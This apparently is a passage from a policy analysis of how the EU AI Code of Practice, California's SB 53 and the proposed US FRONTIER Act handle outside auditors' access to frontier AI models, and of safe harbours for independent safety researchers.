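The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a current requirement for access, but it applies only to companies that sign it. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code ties "appropriate" to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Since best practice means what providers generally accept, providers can keep that standard low if they all give little access.

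For monitoring after release, the code requires signatories to give outside evaluators access to the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures and to its written reasoning. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also calls for adequate resources but doesn't specify a number of queries or an amount of computing capacity.

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. It sets no access level, query budget or amount of computing capacity for audits.

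The most detailed US proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. The House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

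The bill would require two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months.

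Verifiers would get "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for their work. "Systems" could include the model itself, but the access clause doesn't mention weights, log-probabilities, queries or computing capacity. A developer and a verifier could therefore disagree about whether three million queries, or any access to gradients, were reasonably necessary. The Department of Commerce could settle such questions in the minimum requirements it would have to set for these assessments. A developer that denied required access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

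Several provisions would have changed the terms of an investigation like the one at OpenAI. The department could order an assessment after a serious incident, and verifiers would have to consider risks from models that a company uses only internally. Their reports would have to describe any material limits on scope or access. Companies could remove trade secrets and security details from the public version, but the government could see the full report and review redactions that officials considered too broad.

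### Researchers who break the terms of service

The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection would not help an independent researcher who breaks a provider's terms of service by trying to get past its safeguards. The provider could close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

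Brundage and colleagues recommend that lawmakers and developers create safe harbours, which are promises of protection for anyone who meets certain conditions. These would cover people who do safety research and auditing in good faith and follow established best practices, but victims of real harm would still have someone to hold responsible.

The conditions would have to exclude people who only claim to be researchers. Someone distilling a model could describe their queries as an audit, so a provider might ask for a research plan in advance or a private report of any vulnerability found. Requiring the provider's approval for each study would defeat much of the purpose, because the provider could reject studies likely to embarrass it.

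Protection from lawsuits would not stop a provider's classifiers from wrongly flagging an audit as distillation, so a useful safe harbour would also need a quick way to appeal a ban and restore the account.
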